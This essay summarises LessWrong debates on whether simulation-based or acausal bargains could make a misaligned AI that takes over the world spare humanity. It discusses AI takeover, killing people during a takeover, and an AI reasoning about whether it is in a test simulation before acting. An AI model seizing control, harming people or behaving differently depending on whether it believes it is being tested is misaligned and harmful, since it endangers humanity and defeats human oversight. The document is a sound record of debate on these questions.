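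In each simulation, a society on the verge of building advanced AI loses control of it. The AI passes the test if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves the humans unharmed, and rewrites itself so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails can expect at best a server to run on. The reward shrinks with the number of people the AI kills while taking over, but Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that left some people alive and free.

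A real AI that rewrites itself in this way can then conquer the rest of the universe. As it spreads, it will become more confident that it is real, because few simulators would simulate so much space. But by then it will have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability *s* that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans gains it ten planets if it is simulated and costs it one if it is real, so it should spare them if

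10*s* > 1 − *s*

which means *s* must be above 1/11, or about 9%. In one of Matolcsi's examples, civilisations keep control in half of all branches, and each that does so runs two simulations. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over, so *s* is 2/3. Sparing the humans is worth an average of about 6.3 planets to the AI.

Others in the discussion, including Soares, replied that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that reasons acausally. It would value a million simulations that each gave it ten planets no more than one that gave it ten million planets. Matolcsi agreed, but thought the first AI to take over might well reason causally, as many people do, in which case the number of simulations would matter.

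The AI also has to think of these particular simulators. Matolcsi argued that it would ask who might want to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that successful descendants of humanity would be an obvious answer. One purpose of the post was to give the AI evidence that some humans would carry out the plan. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which discusses Nelson's idea, is addressed to the AI. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests whether it is kind to humans, and that this simulation may be one of several nested inside each other.

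### What it would cost to spare the Earth

A single planet is a trivial loss to an AI that can take over billions of galaxies. The AI may lose more from delay, because it can't turn the whole Earth into a factory for spacecraft if it leaves the planet habitable. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that each year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Rival civilisations could also claim territory in the meantime. Matolcsi assumed that the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have reached Earth by now, and estimated the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

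Whether a surviving civilisation can afford this depends on how common such civilisations are. Let *w* be the share of branches, by quantum weight, in which one keeps control, and suppose an AI takes over in all the others. Sparing its humans costs each AI a fraction *c* of its universe, and each surviving civilisation pays a fraction *y* of its own. An AI that values resources equally in every branch gains from the bargain if

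*w* × *y* > (1 − *w*) × *c*

The table shows the smallest payment that satisfies this when *c* is one part in 100 million.

| Share of branches that keep control | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 parts in 100 million |
| 1% | About 1 part in a million |
| 0.1% | About 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1% |
| 1 in a billion | Ten times everything they have |

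Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who largely agreed with Matolcsi, guessed that evolved life of any kind keeps control in about 1% of cases and would spend a millionth of its resources on saving others. According to the table, that would be just about enough to compensate the AI for a year's delay. If the AI lost no time, it would need far less compensation. Soares estimated that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so even civilisations that survived in only one branch in a billion could trade about 10⁻¹⁵ of their resources for one.

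The LessWrong user habryka thought the AI would lose much more by sparing people. If left alone, they might build a rival AI, and the first AI would be unable to use Earth, the best available base for its expansion. Matolcsi agreed that a takeover could be very violent but didn't see why an AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina. Matolcsi also suggested that the AI might want to spend time thinking before it launched any spacecraft, and that it could build its factories on Mars.

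The humans always give up more than they save, because the AI would otherwise gain nothing. Matolcsi acknowledged that someone who values every planet equally, wherever it is, would therefore refuse the deal. The deal appeals to people who care much more about keeping one inhabited Earth than about adding another planet to billions. Soares doubted that survivors would want to give up resources for this, and guessed that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that people who warn that AI will kill everyone's children should be willing to give up a billionth of the universe to prevent it.

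### Which civilisation pays

Someone can think humanity has a 20% chance of keeping control of AI without thinking that it keeps control in 20% of branches. As Soares pointed out, the outcome might depend mainly on how hard it is to keep control, which is the same in every branch. If so, humans like us keep control in nearly all branches or in almost none. If it is almost none, people need the insurance most, but there are very few survivors to provide it.

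Soares illustrated this with 75 quantum coin tosses. If humanity could survive only by winning all of them, the branches where it survived would have one part in 2⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave away everything, they would struggle to buy a single star for the people in the other branches.

Soares accepted that there would be more survivors in branches that split off longer ago, where different people were born and history went differently, but they would also have many more doomed populations to save and less reason to choose ours. The survivors most likely to care about us are those who were the same people as us until recently, and if our branch fails, almost all of them will have failed too.

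Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that Soares's own work on AI safety implies a larger share of survivors. Suppose that work reduces the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A quantum event 35 years earlier could easily have decided whether Soares, or someone equally useful, was born. A single such event can then change the outcome in about one branch in ten billion, which is far more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares answered that it makes sense to act on the possibility that the outcome is still open, even if it turns out not to be. Soares guessed that if our branch is doomed, saving it from now on would take more than 75 lucky coin tosses, but saving it from fifty years ago would probably have taken fewer.

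The reply makes the most extreme figure harder to believe, but it doesn't show that survivors could offer enough resources for the insurance. Greenblatt admitted that one branch in ten billion would be a poor basis for trade. By the formula above, survivors that rare could still trade for a few star systems, but they could not compensate an AI for a year's delay.

Greenblatt also suggested a much larger insurance pool. Many alien civilisations may be about as competent as ours and just as uncertain whether they will keep control of AI. They could all benefit from a policy under which those that succeed use some of their resources to cover the rest. Greenblatt thought that more than 0.1% of them would succeed even if alignment turned out to be hard. Each successful civilisation would then have to give up about one part in 100,000 of its resources to cover a year's delay for all the others.

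Soares compared this to a heavy smoker with a large throat tumour who asks healthy people to join an insurance pool with him. They might give him money out of charity, but they wouldn't insure him. Greenblatt answered that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. Similarly, Bill and Rose could insure each other only until they looked at the result of their quantum coin toss. A civilisation can do the equivalent of looking by thinking harder about its own chances, and if it finds that it is safe, it will have no selfish reason to join. Only updateless agents, or those that care about the others anyway, would still contribute.

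### Are the payers saving themselves?

Matolcsi thought that people today could take some credit for the rescue, because their willingness to make the trade is linked to that of the people who would actually make it. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman from a fire and says he would do the same if he were strong enough. The child's decision is slightly like the firefighter's, but it did almost nothing to save the woman.

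Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilisation that split off long ago, but not for branches where many of the same people are alive and face the same choice. Another commenter, Mitchell_Porter, said credit belongs only to whoever makes a decision, no matter how similar someone else's reasoning is.

The AI cares only whether somebody will compensate it, so it doesn't need to settle who deserves the credit. But people who hope for rescue need to know whether their own choice is evidence about the rescuers. If it is, a generation that decides it would never compensate such an AI has learned that others like it probably won't either. If the rescuers are very different from us, our decision is almost no evidence about theirs, and we are relying on their charity.

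### Finding the AIs worth paying

A surviving civilisation would also have to know what the AIs in other branches want. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks, and that the survivors would have trouble working out which AI had killed their counterparts. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quetzal_rainbow supposed that describing an AI's values takes 100 yes-or-no facts. A civilisation that gave ten planets to every possible kind of AI would then need about 10³¹ planets, far more than it would have.

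Matolcsi's answer was that no single civilisation has to pay them all. Each can use a quantum random process to choose one kind of AI to pay, and different branches will choose different kinds. If a fraction *f* of hostile AIs want paperclips, and civilisations choose paperclips with probability *f*, the bargain is worthwhile for those AIs when

*w* × *y* × *f* > (1 − *w*) × *c* × *f*

The *f* appears on both sides and cancels out, so having more kinds of AI does not raise the price.

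This works only if the civilisations choose each kind of AI about as often as it arises. Soares doubted that they could, and compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box and has since spread out. A plausible arrangement of the particles is easy to describe, but almost none would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, most of the AIs that a civilisation could imagine might never arise in any branch, so most of the resources it gave away would go to AIs that had nobody to spare. If it needed 30 more yes-or-no facts to pick out the AIs that do arise, only about a billionth of what it gave away would reach them.

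Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant. It knows the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it, but it can't tell whether those details belong to a real history or to one that a simulator made up. Unless something reveals the simulation, the AI has no reason to think itself more likely to be real. The simulators could also use real planets, by waiting for life to evolve there and build an AI. Such an AI would have arisen through the same physical processes as any other.

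After a long exchange, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would take his side. While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that this part of the argument had been wrong, and the bet never went ahead. A commenter, dxu, was not persuaded and argued that an ideal reasoner would notice if its world did not fit any real history. Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, but thought this made little difference if the payers could use real planets.

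Soares still thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication. A civilisation could reveal itself to an AI and buy the AI's makers from it, instead of hiding and rewarding the AI with two stars if it gave one to its makers. That would be ordinary causal trade, and the AI would only have to keep a record of its makers' minds until a buyer arrived. The buyers might be kind, but Soares expected them to act on their own wishes more often than on an agreement, so what they did with the minds would probably be strange rather than nice. The trade would also come too late for people who wanted to go on living on Earth.

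### Rival simulators

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, noted that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations of young AIs, so that they expected to be in a world where nobody rewards kindness. If AIs win in most branches, they could easily run more simulations than the humans do. But Bushnaq expected the number of simulations not to affect the final bargain, which would give humans a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning.

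Matolcsi answered that the AI would have to outbid the humans as well as run more simulations. The earlier calculation supports this for an AI that wants planets. Simulations that give the young AI nothing whatever it does reduce the probability that it is real and the probability that it is in a human simulation by the same factor. To make the young AI ruthless, the older one would have to reward ruthlessness, giving up planets to spare a younger version of itself from giving up one. As the table shows, Bushnaq's conclusion about the humans' share still holds for AIs that reason acausally.

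TsviBT asked why an AI should try to please the descendants of humans rather than those of crows, whales or the ancient relatives of crocodiles. The crocodiles' relatives would have far more to offer if they had a 20% chance of eventually building a friendly AI and humans had a 0.01% chance. Matolcsi replied that a civilisation descended from another species would probably have no special interest in how an AI treats humans, whereas people who had lived through the danger themselves would.

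### Offer or threat

Nelson's plan was a deterrent. Soares argued that a sensible AI ignores threats because giving in to them invites more. Matolcsi also opposed threats, on moral grounds, and meant his own plan to leave every simulated AI glad to have been created.

Armstrong's test for extortion compares an offer with what would have happened without it. Ten planets for an AI that wants planets is a genuine offer by that test, because the AI gets no planets from the simulators if it refuses, and it would have got none from them if they had never run the simulation.

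The test has a different result for an AI that cares only about its own survival or its own experiences. Matolcsi suggested asking more of such an AI. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that served human aims, give it a 50% chance of surviving if it merely spared the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. Soares objected that an AI that cares about the average experience of all its copies would be better off if nobody ran these simulations. The simulators would be creating copies in danger to influence it, which makes the proposal a threat. Greenblatt added that anyone else could exploit such an AI in the same way, so it would have little left to give the humans. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the plan would probably fail.

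### Whether the survivors would keep the promise

An AI has to decide during or soon after its takeover whether to spare people, and it may not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. Greenblatt noted that the civilisations would know this. If the AI's early choices can't depend on what they will do, they gain nothing by rewarding those choices, and the acausal version of the trade may fail. A binding promise made beforehand could help.

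Wei Dai doubted that anybody can make such a promise. A child might vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books, but the adult he becomes will ignore the vow. Similarly, people who have survived the arrival of advanced AI may see no reason to give up planets for a danger that has passed. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. Dai replied that this comparison understates the sacrifice, because a rich adult gets little from the last part of his fortune, whereas a future civilisation may value every part of its resources equally.

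The AI doesn't need to be certain that the survivors will pay. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that it would put the chance at about 50% and still accept. A civilisation would only need to double the payment to make up for those odds. But if Dai is right that the survivors would have no reason to pay, the AI could probably work that out too. Buck, a commenter who thought acausal trade could be dangerous, advised people to promise only that they would think carefully about the plan later. Matolcsi eventually agreed that nobody should make a stronger commitment until people understand how to deal with blackmail.

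### Whether it should change anything now

Almost everyone in the discussion thought preventing an AI takeover remained the priority. Habryka described the bargain as a multiplier on success, because humanity can insure doomed branches only with the resources it controls in the others. Work that makes an aligned AI more likely therefore also increases the resources available for insurance. Matolcsi agreed that the details were not an urgent research topic, and warned that an AI that accepted the deal might still kill billions of people during its takeover.

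One reader replied to the 2010 comment with a more drastic suggestion. If a hostile AI is better than no AI, the reader wrote, somebody could prepare one, lock it away, and release it if another disaster was about to destroy humanity. The reader admitted that this could easily go wrong. The plan would help only if the bargain worked, and preparing the AI would create the danger that the bargain is meant to insure against.

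The main practical disagreement was about what to tell the public. Matolcsi argued that nobody should put the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 80% without answering the argument, and Greenblatt agreed. Soares was willing to add that aliens might buy copies of people's minds, but not to say so every time. Habryka objected that one could defend almost any prediction by promising to simulate worlds in which it came true. Greenblatt replied that this bargain is different because it could save people in the original branch, and guessed that such insurance had about a 35% chance of mattering, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of the odds.

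In 2025 the commenter Noosphere89 wrote that the scheme probably fails because keeping the Earth habitable restricts the AI too much, an objection similar to habryka's. A LessWrong post in May 2025 asked whether civilisations should make some choices at random if one survivor can rescue others. Randomising could help with Soares's worry that similar civilisations will all fail together, since some would try approaches the rest had rejected. In February 2026 another post asked whether reward-seeking AIs will respond to distant incentives, which they would have to do for the simulations to influence them.

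Mitchell_Porter was sceptical of this whole style of argument. Before 2012, physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson, but many also expected other new particles alongside it and wrote thousands of papers about them. Only the Higgs was found. Mitchell_Porter thought people who theorise about bargains between superintelligences might likewise be right that advanced AI will bring something strange, but wrong about what.
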